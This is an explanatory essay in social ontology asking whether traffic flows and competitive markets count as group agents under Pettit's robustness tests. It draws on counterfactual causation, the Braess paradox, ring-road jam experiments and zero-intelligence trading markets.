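# Are markets, crowds and coordinated groups agents? How robustness tests compare them with firms and political parties

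## What makes a group an agent, and what a robustness test asks

Group agency is the capacity of people to act together as a single agent, with goals and beliefs about the world that belong to the group. It is a topic in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what groups, institutions and other social things are. It also matters outside philosophy because courts, voters and customers hold some groups responsible much as they would a person.

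Ordinary speech doesn't show which groups are agents. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University and the Australian National University, opens his essay *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* (2014) with three examples. People say that the bond market is unsettled, that the X-generation (born roughly between the mid-1960s and 1980) has its own outlook, and that the bathers on a beach acted bravely when they saved a swimmer. These statements have the same grammar as saying that a company broke its promise or that a party changed its mind. But Pettit holds that companies, parties, churches, trade unions, clubs and states are agents, and that the market, the generation and the bathers are not. His reason concerns what would happen if the people, their private wishes or the conditions were a little different.

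### Sets, groups, joint actions and agents

Generation X would count as an aggregative group in the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's scheme, which Shussett lays out in *Group Agency*. Members of such a group share a property, in this case a span of birth years, and need have no other connection. Strictly speaking, removing one person leaves a different set of people. Pettit and his long-time co-author Christian List distinguish mere collections, whose identity changes with their membership, from groups whose identity can survive the change. A village is still the same village after a century in which every household died out or moved away and others came. But it may not have pursued anything as a village during that century, so a group can survive turnover without acting as a group.

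The bathers perform a joint action, which is something several people do together on a shared plan. Philosophers disagree about what makes the plan shared. Seumas Miller requires only that each person act in the true belief that together they will achieve an end each of them has. Michael Bratman requires intentions that mesh, so that each person's plan leaves room for the others', though the plans need not match. Margaret Gilbert goes further and holds that people who commit themselves jointly, even two people out for a walk, form a "plural subject". On any of these accounts, a joint action can begin and end in an afternoon. Pettit uses "group agent" for a group that is itself an agent, with its own goals and representations. Bathers who link arms to reach a swimmer can act together without forming a group agent.

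List and Pettit argue that, in the right circumstances, a group agent can form without any joint intention to form it. Shussett stresses structure rather than size, meaning how the members interact and how the group in fact functions. He notes that in a large group agent, such as a terrorist network, some members may not know that others exist.

### The kitchen robot

Pettit defines an agent as a system organised to pursue goals in light of how it represents its surroundings. Pursuing a goal is not enough on its own. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent for that, because it only has to cope with the angle of the light.

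His example of a very simple agent is a household robot. Its one goal is to keep glasses, cups and bottles upright on a flat surface such as a kitchen table. Receptors scan the table and register whether each object is standing or lying. Wheels, a gripper and levers let the robot move around and lift objects. If a bottle is lying on its side, the robot drives over, grips it and stands it up.

That single performance proves little, because a spring-loaded arm that happened to be in the right position could do the same. To test the robot further, we can vary the set-up by moving the bottle to the far end of the table, turning it to point the other way, or swapping it for a short, wide cup. The robot then drives farther, approaches from the other side, or widens its grip, but it still stands the object upright each time.

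When the robot's movements change and the result stays the same, it's hard to avoid concluding that something in the robot selects movements by the result they lead to. For so simple a device, that is what it means to have a goal. The movements also couldn't change in the right way unless some state inside the robot varied with the bottle's position and shape and then steered the arm. That state is a representation, though Pettit leaves open what form it takes. It need not be a picture of the bottle, and the robot need not experience the bottle.

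We can still infer that the robot is an agent if it sometimes makes mistakes. Odd lighting may mislead its receptors about where a cup is, which in the traditional vocabulary of belief and desire gives it a false belief. Its action can also fail, as when an object near the table's edge ends up on the floor. Pettit requires the robot's beliefs and actions to be reliable only when circumstances are normal by some independent standard.

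Pettit excludes two devices that an observer could mistake for agents. The first is a puppet steered by remote control. It rights every bottle, however the situation varies, but the goal and the representations are the operator's. If someone who wanted bottles on the floor took over the controls, the puppet would stop righting them. The second device runs on a pre-programmed look-up table, in which its designer has listed every scene the receptors could deliver and the correct movement for each. It also rights every bottle, but no state in the device represents the bottle and combines with a goal to produce the movement, because the designer worked out every movement in advance.

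These exclusions are in slight tension with another part of the view. List and Pettit are functionalists about agency. They judge a system by what it does, not by what it consists of, and they write that the attitudes it deserves depend on how it interacts with its environment. Functionalism leaves room for group agents, whereas analytic philosophers have usually assumed that mental states are inside individual heads, which makes a group's intention look impossible. But the puppet and the look-up table interact with the kitchen exactly as the robot does, so ruling them out requires looking at how the behaviour is produced. The same is true of groups. A subsidiary that carries out all its owner's instructions may be a puppet in this sense. A group whose members have authorised one person to decide for all of them need not be, since that person is part of the group's own organisation. List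 and Pettit place such a dictatorship at one end of a range of possible group agents.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it taking the "intentional stance" when an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as if it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. An observer can take this stance towards a person, a chess computer or a bond market. Philosophers dispute whether a system counts as an agent just because such predictions succeed.

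The robot also shows how little the definition requires. Carol Rovane, another philosopher of group agency, thinks a true group agent must be able to deliberate and to criticise itself from its own point of view, which no bottle-righting machine can do. Pettit also expects more of human groups, above all conversability, the capacity to speak through authorised spokespersons and to make and honour commitments. These requirements go beyond bare agency, so they are relevant only to groups that can at least match the robot.

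### Changes outside and changes inside

Moving the bottle changes the robot's circumstances. A system has situational robustness when its goal-directed pattern persists through such changes because the system adjusts its behaviour. It has internal robustness when the pattern persists through changes within the system, as when the robot still rights bottles after a worn wheel is replaced or a different make of processor is fitted. In a group, internal changes are changes of members or changes in what the members privately want and believe.

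Pettit requires situational robustness because, as the sunflower example showed, anything that regularly reaches one end state in one setting would otherwise be an agent. Pettit also thinks that the question of what a corporation would do if its main supplier failed has an answer, though perhaps a blurred one, because the corporation has procedures for revising its plans. When people have come together for a single task in a single place, nothing about the group settles the same question, so one can only guess what those individuals would think of next.

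Internal robustness matters because if a pattern lasts only as long as particular people want particular things, those people and their wants explain it, and ascribing a goal to the group adds nothing. Pettit therefore requires a group agent to update its attitudes "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". This sets two tests, one in which new people fill the old roles (a change *of* personnel) and one in which the same people change their minds (a change *in* personnel).

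Both requirements concern what would happen if certain changes occurred, so a group can satisfy them without undergoing those changes. Pettit allows for a group that dissolves before it has to revise any of its attitudes. Because nobody can observe changes that did not happen, investigators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as past turnover, comparable groups that faced other conditions and, occasionally, experiments.

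Changes in what members want need some care, because members of an organised group have two kinds of attitudes. Suppose a sailing club with seven members decides by majority vote to sell its only boat. The secretary loves the boat and voted to keep it, but she draws up the papers because the club voted to sell and the paperwork is her job. Her fondness for the boat is a group-independent attitude, because she would have it whether or not she belonged to the club. Her readiness to prepare the sale is a group-dependent attitude, a disposition to do something because the group requires it of her. Someone who knew only the members' group-independent attitudes would have trouble explaining why she helped with the sale.

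Pettit calls what the secretary does acquiescence, and he requires little for it. Members must play their parts intentionally, at least in the weak sense that they foresee that their actions will help the group to act. They need not play them gladly, or even have a decent alternative. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation acquiesces in this sense, and so does someone who follows instructions to please a friend.

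Acquiescence often depends on private motives such as wages, friendship or fear, so no club or company would survive if everyone's motives changed enough. Internal robustness therefore has to mean that a group survives a fair range of changes in its members' private aims, as long as they are still willing, for whatever reason, to do what their roles require.

In the 2014 essay Pettit admits that he cannot say how wide a range of conditions an agent must handle, and his later paper doesn't set a threshold either. There he requires only that the variations be "intuitively" more significant than those the sunflower meets, and that a group agent cope with the range of situations for which it is organised. Even the robot would presumably be helpless on a staircase or in front of a wine cask. A critic can fairly complain that, without a threshold, people can apply the test so that it admits the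 groups they already believed were agents and excludes the others. This complaint is strongest for groups in the middle of the scale. A pattern that collapses when one person leaves or one condition changes is below any sensible threshold, and one that persists through decades of turnover and upheaval is above it. In between, the test can honestly show only that one group's pattern survives more kinds of change than another's.

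### Causes that work however they are realised

A sceptic may reply that the group level causes nothing, whatever survives a robustness test. On this view, everything the sailing club does, its members do, and their votes and signatures are enough to bring about the sale, so the club's decision has nothing left to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used what he called the exclusion principle to raise a parallel worry about minds and brains. A higher-level property supervenes on lower-level ones when it cannot change unless they do. According to the principle, if a lower-level property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can also cause that effect.

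Frank Jackson and Pettit answered around 1990 with the idea of program explanation. When water boils in a sealed flask and cracks the glass, a particular molecule strikes the bond that gives way, but if it had missed, another would have broken the glass a moment later. The water's temperature "programs for" the crack, meaning it makes it almost certain that some molecule will break the glass. The temperature therefore explains why the flask was bound to break, which identifying the molecule does not.

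In 2009 List and Peter Menzies, a philosopher at Macquarie University, gave a related idea exact conditions. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, treat causes as difference-makers. The presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of a property G when both of these hold:

(i) F is present □→ G is present

(ii) F is absent □→ G is absent

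The symbol □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Such a conditional is true when its second half holds in all the closest possible situations where its first half holds. In plain words, G would be present if F were present, and absent if F were absent.

Their example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red things. When it pecks at a crimson target, does it peck because the target is red or because it is crimson? Crimson satisfies (i), since the pigeon pecks at every crimson target. But it is too specific to satisfy (ii), because a target that was not crimson would most likely have been another red, and the pigeon would have pecked at that too. Red satisfies both. A cause can also be too broad. Suppose a drug cures a patient at any dose of 150 mg or more, but at no smaller dose. "More than 50 mg" fails (i),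 because 100 mg does nothing, and "exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because 200 mg would have worked. A dose of at least 150 mg made the difference.

On David Lewis's standard theory of such conditionals, the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is, so (i) is automatically true if F and G are both in fact present. List and Menzies drop that rule and count near variants of the actual situation as equally close. This makes (i) a test of robustness, because G must follow F in those variants too.

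Let M be a higher-level property, N the lower-level state that realises it on this occasion, and B the effect. List and Menzies call the causal relation between M and B realisation-insensitive if B is still present in some of the closest situations where N is absent but M remains. If B is absent in all of those situations, the relation is realisation-sensitive. They prove that a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one, the reverse of Kim's principle. If M makes a difference to B and the relation is realisation-insensitive, then N does not make a difference to B, because "N is absent □→ B is absent" is false.

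They apply this to experiments in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets. A program predicted the reach from average firing rates with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of individual firings give the same average, so if this exact sequence had not occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention and produced the same reach. On the difference-making account, the cause of the reach was therefore the intention rather than the exact sequence of firings.

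The sailing club has the same structure, with members in place of neurons. M is a majority for selling, N is the exact pattern of who voted how, and B is the sale. Seven people who each vote yes or no can produce 128 patterns, and 64 of them contain a majority for selling. If this pattern had not occurred, another of the 64 might well have, and the boat would still have been sold, so the majority made the difference. But if one member owns the only trailer and no sale goes through unless she votes yes, a majority without her can't sell the boat. Condition (i) then fails for the majority, and saying that the club decided hides the fact that the sale depends on her vote.

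Kim replies that by causation he means production, the actual bringing about of an effect, which he takes to be stronger than any pattern of what would have happened. List and Menzies answer that he never explains what production is, and that the obvious way to explain it, as reliable sufficiency, has absurd results, such as that a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with them that Kim's problem depends on a slanted conception of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on the distinction between properties that are sensitive to their realisation and properties that are not. This criticism has some force, because whether a relation counts as insensitive depends on which situations count as close, and the logic does not settle that, so the threshold missing from Pettit's account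 is missing here too.

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, applied the approach to a dispute between political scientists who explain events by individuals and their interactions and those who give states, institutions or cultures an independent causal role. They agree with the individualists that political phenomena result from individual attitudes and behaviour, but argue that a description at the level of individuals can miss properties that matter for the explanation. In the sailing club, for example, a full list of the seven votes does not explain why the boat was sold unless we also know that a majority decides.

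Insensitivity to realisation shows that a higher-level cause is at work, but it doesn't make anything an agent. Boiling water cracks a flask whichever molecules are in it, yet the water has no goals. A group can likewise contain higher-level causes without having a single goal.

### Four questions to put to a group

An investigator therefore needs several questions. Someone has first to name the pattern, that is, say what the group supposedly pursues, and can then ask:

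1. Does the pattern survive replacing the members? The replacements should be ordinary outsiders who could plausibly take the places, since a group of hand-picked twins would tell an observer nothing.

2. Does it survive changing their private aims? Here the same people stay and want different things, within the range that leaves them willing to play their parts. The sailing club passes if the secretary can fall in or out of love with the boat and the papers still get done.

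3. Does it survive changed circumstances? Behaviour that simply carries on as before is no pass. The group has to do something different, and the difference has to serve the same goal, as the robot's wider grip did.

4. Do the members' group-independent attitudes already explain it? If one can derive the pattern from what people privately want and believe, together with the situation they are in, a goal of the group's own has no work left to do. This can undo a good result on the first question. When newcomers arrive with the same private wants as the people they replace, the old pattern will reappear even if no group was ever pursuing it.

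## Traffic flows

A longer argument of Pettit's also begins with the question of whether members' own attitudes already explain a group's pattern. In the 2014 essay, he illustrates this with an ambulance that, at rush hour, turns off one jammed street, meets a queue in the next, and then meets another. Someone watching from a helicopter could predict the scene fairly well by supposing that the traffic wants to keep the ambulance from the hospital.

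The argument concerns people who have no recognised way of deciding what they think and will do as a group. It covers both the case where the drivers' own attitudes explain the traffic pattern and the case where they don't.

If the drivers' separate aims and circumstances explain why traffic blocks an ambulance, there is no reason to treat the traffic as a group agent. Each driver wants to get home, the lanes are full and there is nowhere to pull over, so the ambulance gets stuck. Pettit treats the competitive market the same way, since what buyers and sellers separately want explains what the market does.

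If the drivers' attitudes don't explain the pattern, it is hard to believe the pattern is real. Drivers with nothing against the ambulance would have to keep making exactly the moves that obstruct it, even when it changed its route. An observer would attribute a few such episodes to coincidence and wouldn't expect another. Pettit thinks the pattern would be credible only if we discovered that the drivers had committed themselves to a common voice and were acting as it required. But then they would be an organised group and no longer just traffic. Either way, we have no reason to see a group agent among people who lack a common voice.

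In his 2023 paper, Pettit separates five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing a purpose, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The kitchen robot has only flexibility. If the ambulance argument fails, a human group might also be an agent through flexibility alone, with nobody to speak for it.

### Patterns that nobody arranged

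When a traffic pattern seems foreign to what the drivers want, it may have a shared cause rather than being a coincidence or the result of agreement among the drivers. If rush hour gives each junction a 90 per cent chance of a queue, independently of the others, an ambulance that crosses five junctions will meet a queue at every one about 59 per cent of the time. This requires no agreement, and an observer can safely expect the same pattern tomorrow.

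A second possibility is that someone at the traffic office turns the lights red along the ambulance's route. The blockage would then follow the ambulance from street to street, as a goal-directed pattern should, but the drivers would be controlled from outside, like the remote-controlled puppet.

Even drivers who actually coordinate may have no way to speak or decide as a group. Suppose twenty taxi drivers agree by text message to block the hospital road for an hour. That is a joint action, but the drivers have no spokesperson and no procedure for deciding what to do if the police arrive.

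Pettit can accommodate most of this by reading the first alternative broadly, so that drivers' attitudes count as explaining a pattern even when they do so together with the road layout, the lights and the ways cars obstruct each other. That seems the right reading, but it leaves less for the common voice to explain. The common voice becomes one candidate explanation for whatever remains after an investigator has ruled out shared causes, outside control and side effects of ordinary driving.

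Ruling them out is partly a matter of practical tests, such as sending a delivery van along the ambulance's route at the same hour. If the van takes as long as the ambulance, the cars aren't responding to the ambulance.

### A quantity nobody wants minimised

Side effects of ordinary driving are the hardest of these to recognise because they can look purposeful. Route choice is the clearest example. In 1952 the British transport researcher John Wardrop described what is now called Wardrop equilibrium, in which every route in use between two places takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. No driver acting alone can then save time by switching routes.

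Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, analysed congested road networks in these terms. Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, traces how they got there. Between 1952 and 1954 they began with an individual traveller who picks the cheapest route, and they used conditions for a constrained optimum that the mathematicians Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had recently derived. The result was an optimisation problem whose solution is the equilibrium. The quantity to minimise, now called the Beckmann function, is

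z = Σₐ ∫ tₐ(ω) dω, with each integral running from 0 to qₐ.

Here a stands for a stretch of road, qₐ for the flow of cars on it, and tₐ(ω) for the time it takes to drive that stretch when the flow is ω. The flows on the routes can't be negative and must add up to the trips people make. If the driving time on each stretch depends only on the flow there and never falls as that flow rises, the flows that minimise z are the Wardrop equilibrium.

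The course text *Beckmann's mathematical programming formulation* says that its author knows of no intuitive motivation for the Beckmann function, z. It helps somewhat to imagine that drivers enter the roads one at a time and that each records the journey time on joining, ignoring everyone who comes later. The function is the sum of those recorded times. This differs from the total time people actually spend driving, because cars that join later also slow down the earlier ones.

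An example with two roads, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, shows the difference. One road always takes 1 hour. The other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. As long as x is below 1, the second road is quicker and drivers have a reason to move to it, so in equilibrium they all use it and take an hour.

The Beckmann function for these roads is x²/2 + 1 − x. It falls from x = 0 to x = 1, where it reaches its minimum of 0.5. The average travel time is x² + 1 − x, because a share x spends x hours and the rest spend 1 hour. This average is lowest at x = 1/2, where half the drivers take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes. As drivers move from this best split to the equilibrium, the Beckmann function falls from 0.625 to 0.5, while the average journey lengthens from 45 minutes to an hour.

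We can see why when one driver switches to the second road. She saves 1 − x hours, which is exactly how much the Beckmann function falls per driver who switches. She also slows everyone already on that road, adding x hours to their combined travel time. The average travel time includes this delay, but the Beckmann function does not. So the function falls whenever a driver gains, regardless of the effect on other drivers.

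Such a quantity is an as-if objective, meaning that the system's behaviour minimises it whether or not anything in the system aims to. No driver is trying to minimise the Beckmann function, and hardly any have heard of it. A traffic department that cared about travel times wouldn't want to minimise it either.

The flow still does surprisingly well on some of the robustness questions. If other people in a hurry replace all the commuters, the same equilibrium returns. If the first road is improved so that it takes 36 minutes (0.6 hours), 40 per cent of the drivers will move to it, leaving x = 0.6 on the second road and a 36-minute journey for everybody. The flow has changed and again minimises the Beckmann function, now for the new conditions, which looks rather like the robot widening its grip to fit a cup.

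The flow no longer resembles an agent with a stable goal when the drivers' private aims change. Suppose each driver cared about the delay she causes as much as about her own. She would count x hours on the second road for herself and another x for the others, and compare the total with 1 hour on the first road. The flow would then settle at x = 1/2 and minimise average travel time instead. The apparent goal changes with the drivers' aims because it is only a consequence of them. Even when the road was improved, the function changed to x²/2 + 0.6(1 − x), while each driver's wish to save time stayed the same.

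Whether traffic has an as-if objective can depend on facts unrelated to anyone's aims. If lorries slow cars more than cars slow lorries, mathematicians can't in general write down a function like Beckmann's, although an equilibrium may still exist. It would be odd if adding lorries to a road could remove the traffic's goal while every driver still chose the quickest route.

### A new road that slows everyone

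The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every journey longer. Suppose all drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road that takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 1 hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and everyone's journey takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

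Now the city builds a shortcut between the two midpoints that takes almost no time to drive. A driver can take the northern narrow road, cross over, and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver who tries it needs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour, so others follow. Once everybody does it, each narrow road takes an hour and the journey lasts 2 hours. No driver can save time by switching back, because either of the old routes would now also take 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

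The shortcut adds half an hour to every driver's trip but lowers the Beckmann function from 1.25 to 1. Before it opened, each narrow road contributed 1/8 and each wide road 1/2. Afterwards, each narrow road contributes 1/2 and the wide roads contribute nothing. Anyone who inferred the traffic's goal from the function it minimises would have to conclude that the new road was a success.

A single agent who wanted short journeys and controlled all the cars would leave the shortcut empty. Drivers choosing separately can't, because each would get there faster by using it if the others stayed away. They could agree to avoid it, or the city could close it, but either remedy needs an organisation that the traffic doesn't have.

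### Jams on a ring road

The drivers in these examples choose their routes, but jams can also form when drivers control only their speed. Some traffic engineers have held that every jam is caused by a bottleneck, and that when drivers can't see one, it is farther down the road. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues tested this in Japan by having 22 cars follow one another at about 30 km/h round a circular track of 230 metres, with no junctions, narrow places or overtaking. The cars began evenly spaced, but a jam formed. According to the press report *An accident?* (2008), tiny fluctuations set off a chain reaction in which one driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and eventually someone stops.

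The group then ran a larger experiment on a 314-metre circuit in the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports 19 sessions over two days with between 10 and 40 cars of the same model, which 52 students took turns driving. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with 25 cars but jammed in the sessions with 28 or more. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved round the circuit at about 20 km/h, against the direction of traffic.

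Cars continually join a cluster like this at the back and leave it at the front. The cluster moves at 20 km/h and travels round the track in about a minute, so no car stays in it for long. Few companies replace their members nearly as fast, so if surviving a change of members were enough for agency, a traffic jam would be a better candidate than a family firm.

The jam was less robust to a change in how people drove. On the first day, fluctuations in speed did not rise with the number of cars, even though some sessions had 35 or 40. Tadaki and colleagues attribute this to extreme caution among the drivers and leave the first day's main sessions out of most of their analysis. The first day's result is evidence that a jam depends on the drivers' habits as well as their number, although the experimenters didn't plan the change and only inferred the caution from the results.

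In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring and waited for a stop-and-go wave to form. They then switched one car from following the car ahead closely to aiming for the average speed of the traffic, so the gap in front of it widened when the car ahead sped up and narrowed when that car braked. The researchers had told the other drivers to "put an emphasis on catching up" whenever a gap appeared, which kept those drivers from smoothing out the wave themselves.

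| What controlled the car's speed | Spread of speeds, wave → best controlled period (m/s) | Hard braking, per car per km | Change in cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, with a target speed set from outside | 3.31 → 0.64 | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, with a target speed set from outside | 2.36 → 1.19 | 9.50 → 2.27 | +9.8% |
| Computer, estimating the average from the car's own past speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

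The spread is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Stern and colleagues compare each wave with the best period under control. When they set the target at 8 metres per second in the first experiment, the controlled car went faster than the traffic around it and a wave formed again. Still, the human driver's effect was almost completely reversed when he went back to ordinary driving, with the spread rising from 1.19 to 2.25, close to its original value.

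This experiment tests internal robustness, since the cars and the track stayed the same and only one driver's rule changed. If the group had been pursuing the wave, we would expect the other twenty drivers to make up for the change, as another member of the sailing club would draw up the papers if the secretary fell ill. The other drivers did not make up for it. A group can depend on one person and still be an agent, as a club can depend on the member who owns the trailer. But a club can notice that it is failing and try something else, whereas nothing in the ring of cars could register the loss of the wave as a failure.

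The smooth flow also counts against the claim that only a common voice could make an unexplained pattern credible. An observer who didn't know about the special car would have seen 21 cars settle into an even pace, with hardly any hard braking. This was no coincidence, yet the other drivers had agreed only to follow the car ahead. The purpose belonged to the special car's controller and its designers.

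### Trials on a motorway

One car has more influence on a ring than on an open road, because every other car on the ring is behind it. On an open road, drivers can change lanes, and a car can't affect the traffic ahead of it. In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 roadside cameras recorded the traffic. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed one of these cars through a single traffic wave. Speed variance was 52 per cent lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the car than among those up to 1,400 metres in front.

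Oscillations began to reappear about 600 metres behind the car, and Hayat and colleagues found that the variance across all vehicles up to 1,400 metres behind it was 5 per cent higher than in front. One wave on one morning is limited evidence, but the reappearance is what one would expect if the waves come from the way each driver follows the car ahead, since the drivers farther back had not changed how they drove.

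More recent work covers many more mornings, but it is a calculation, not a trial. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of weekday peak-period data from the same motorway to work out how cars could have made the same trips in the same time at steadier speeds. They allowed each car to fall at most 0.1 miles behind its actual position, and estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars would have been 9.8 to 14.1 per cent lower, depending on the lane. They also warn against overinterpreting the ring-road experiments, where waves were about ten times as dense as on real roads.

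The gap is limited to 0.1 miles because of how other drivers respond to longer ones. Some smoothing methods need a gap of up to 0.2 miles, but Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments, people cut into such gaps from other lanes and impatient drivers behind followed too closely. Nearly everyone on the road would be better off if the gap stayed open, but each driver who sees it has a reason to fill it.

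## Competitive goods markets

A competitive market is a better candidate than traffic for having a purpose of its own, because people in it who look after only themselves often end up serving one another well. Drivers who each take the quickest road, by contrast, can all end up with longer journeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) describes a competitive market as one with many buyers and sellers, comparable goods and neither side knowing more than the other. People in such a market mostly take the price as given and choose how much to buy or sell.

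A price clears the market when buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at that price. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium. The first theorem of welfare economics is that, under certain conditions, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can do better unless someone else does worse. The conditions include equal access to information and no effects on third parties, such as pollution. They never strictly hold in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but real markets often come close enough to look as if someone were running them.

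### A shortage of tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic description of this appearance in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He imagines that a source of tin has failed somewhere in the world. Tin becomes more expensive, and users who can manage with less of it cut back or turn to another material. That raises the price of the other material, so its usual buyers look for substitutes too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never bought tin. Hardly any of them know how it began. They would have done the same if a new use for tin had made it scarce.

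Hayek writes that "the whole acts as one market", although none of its members surveys the whole field. He adds that a single mind might conceivably have reached the same solution if it had all the information scattered among the people involved.

The price of tin varies with its scarcity, much as a state inside the kitchen robot varies with the bottle's position, and the price then guides what people do. The pattern also survives the loss of particular traders. Hayek attributes the steady flow of goods to constant adjustments, including "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", just as another member of the sailing club would step in for a sick secretary. The market even seems to resist when a government caps a price, as queues form, quality falls and some sellers secretly ask for extra money.

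Pettit replies that the market's pattern is only as robust as the traders' own wish to gain. B steps in because A's customer has money to spend, and B can do so without ever thinking about the market as a whole. The club's secretary, by contrast, helps to sell a boat she wanted to keep. Pettit also appeals to parsimony, since attributing goals to the market as well as the traders would add an agent without explaining anything more.

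Parsimony is a reason not to attribute goals to the market, but it doesn't rule out market-level causes. When a higher price makes people use less tin, it hardly matters which users cut back, because others would have done so in their place. The price, like the temperature of the water in the flask, can be a cause without anything having a goal.

Pettit's other claim is about what would happen if traders wanted something other than gain. Economists have come unusually close to testing it.

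### Traders who bid at random

The test grew out of classroom markets. Edward Chamberlin reported in 1948 that when buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in pairs, prices were volatile and the traders missed part of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith replaced the haggling with a continuous double auction. In this auction, buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time, everyone sees them, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. Prices in Smith's auctions quickly approached equilibrium, although each participant knew only their own costs or values.

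In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) describes a market of this kind that he ran in 1989 with six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students at Carnegie Mellon University. One seller, for example, could supply up to six units, the first at a cost of $34 and the second at $46. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low $80s.

Sunder then asked the students to write computer programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students traded by hand. Prices began near $100 and still moved into the predicted range, though they kept fluctuating more than they had when the students traded.

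For a third market, Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy and gave it to all 12 traders. Sellers asked for a random amount between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and what the unit was worth to them. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise profit. Their only restraint was that they never proposed a deal at a loss.

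Economists judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from all trades as a share of the largest total possible. If a unit costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer, trading it creates a gain of $60, however they split it. The students' market and the market of random traders both reached about 99 per cent. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a programming error that would explain this, and published the result in 1993.

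A simple auction shows how random bids can do so well. Suppose a seller who has no costs offers one unit, which is worth $100 to one buyer and $50 to each of a great many others. If every buyer bids at random without exceeding their own value, the highest of the many low-value bids will be just under $50. The $100 buyer will outbid it about half the time. Otherwise the unit goes to someone who values it at $50, and $50 of the possible gain is lost. The average loss is therefore $25 out of a possible $100, so efficiency is 75 per cent.

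The average loss would be no larger if the rivals valued the unit at any other amount. If it is worth $90 to them, they win 90 per cent of the time, but each of their wins wastes only $10, so the average loss is $9. The auction behaves as if someone had traded off the chance of a mistake against its cost, although no bidder has done so. Without a price system, a random draw among so many buyers would almost always give the unit to the wrong one.

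Sunder traces this effect to particular rules. The 75 per cent floor depends on two rules: people must honour their bids, and higher bids take priority. Letting sellers name prices too raises the floor to 81 per cent if traders can keep quoting. If the auction stopped after one round, expected efficiency would be 50 per cent.

Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose ten sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of $50, and five buyers each value a unit at $100. With twice as many sellers as buyers, competition should drive the price down to $50. But random sellers ask for anything between $50 and $200 and random buyers bid anything up to $100, so every trade takes place between $50 and $100. If each pair draws new quotes until they can trade and then splits the difference,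 the average price is $75, which is 50 per cent above equilibrium. Efficiency is still 100 per cent, because all five buyers get a unit.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that random traders' prices converge at all. In a typical trading period of their simulations, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders. It was 1.74 in a model whose traders learn which bids and asks others have been accepting. Miller, in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, likewise describes markets of random traders as nearly as efficient as human ones but much more volatile. So a market can be efficient with very unsophisticated traders, but its price seems to be steady only if they learn.

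### Whose restraint is it?

When Gode and Sunder let the random traders make a loss, so that they could bid more than a unit was worth to them, the market no longer allocated goods efficiently. Their 1993 paper treated the ban on such trades as a budget constraint that the market imposes, which would make efficiency independent of the traders' motives.

Gjerstad and Shachat reject this reading. The organisers of a market have good reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but no reason to stop her from bidding more than the goods are worth to her. They couldn't enforce that second limit anyway, because they don't know how much she values the goods. Gjerstad and Shachat attribute the restraint to the traders, who show a minimal form of rationality by taking part only in trades that don't make them worse off.

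That seems right, so the experiment partly supports Pettit. The market stays efficient when every trader is replaced, and even when the traders have no skill, memory or ambition. This is a wider range of changes than "the wish to gain" suggests, but the market doesn't stay efficient when traders are willing to lose. Sunder now concludes that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough, which is a more modest claim than that none is needed.

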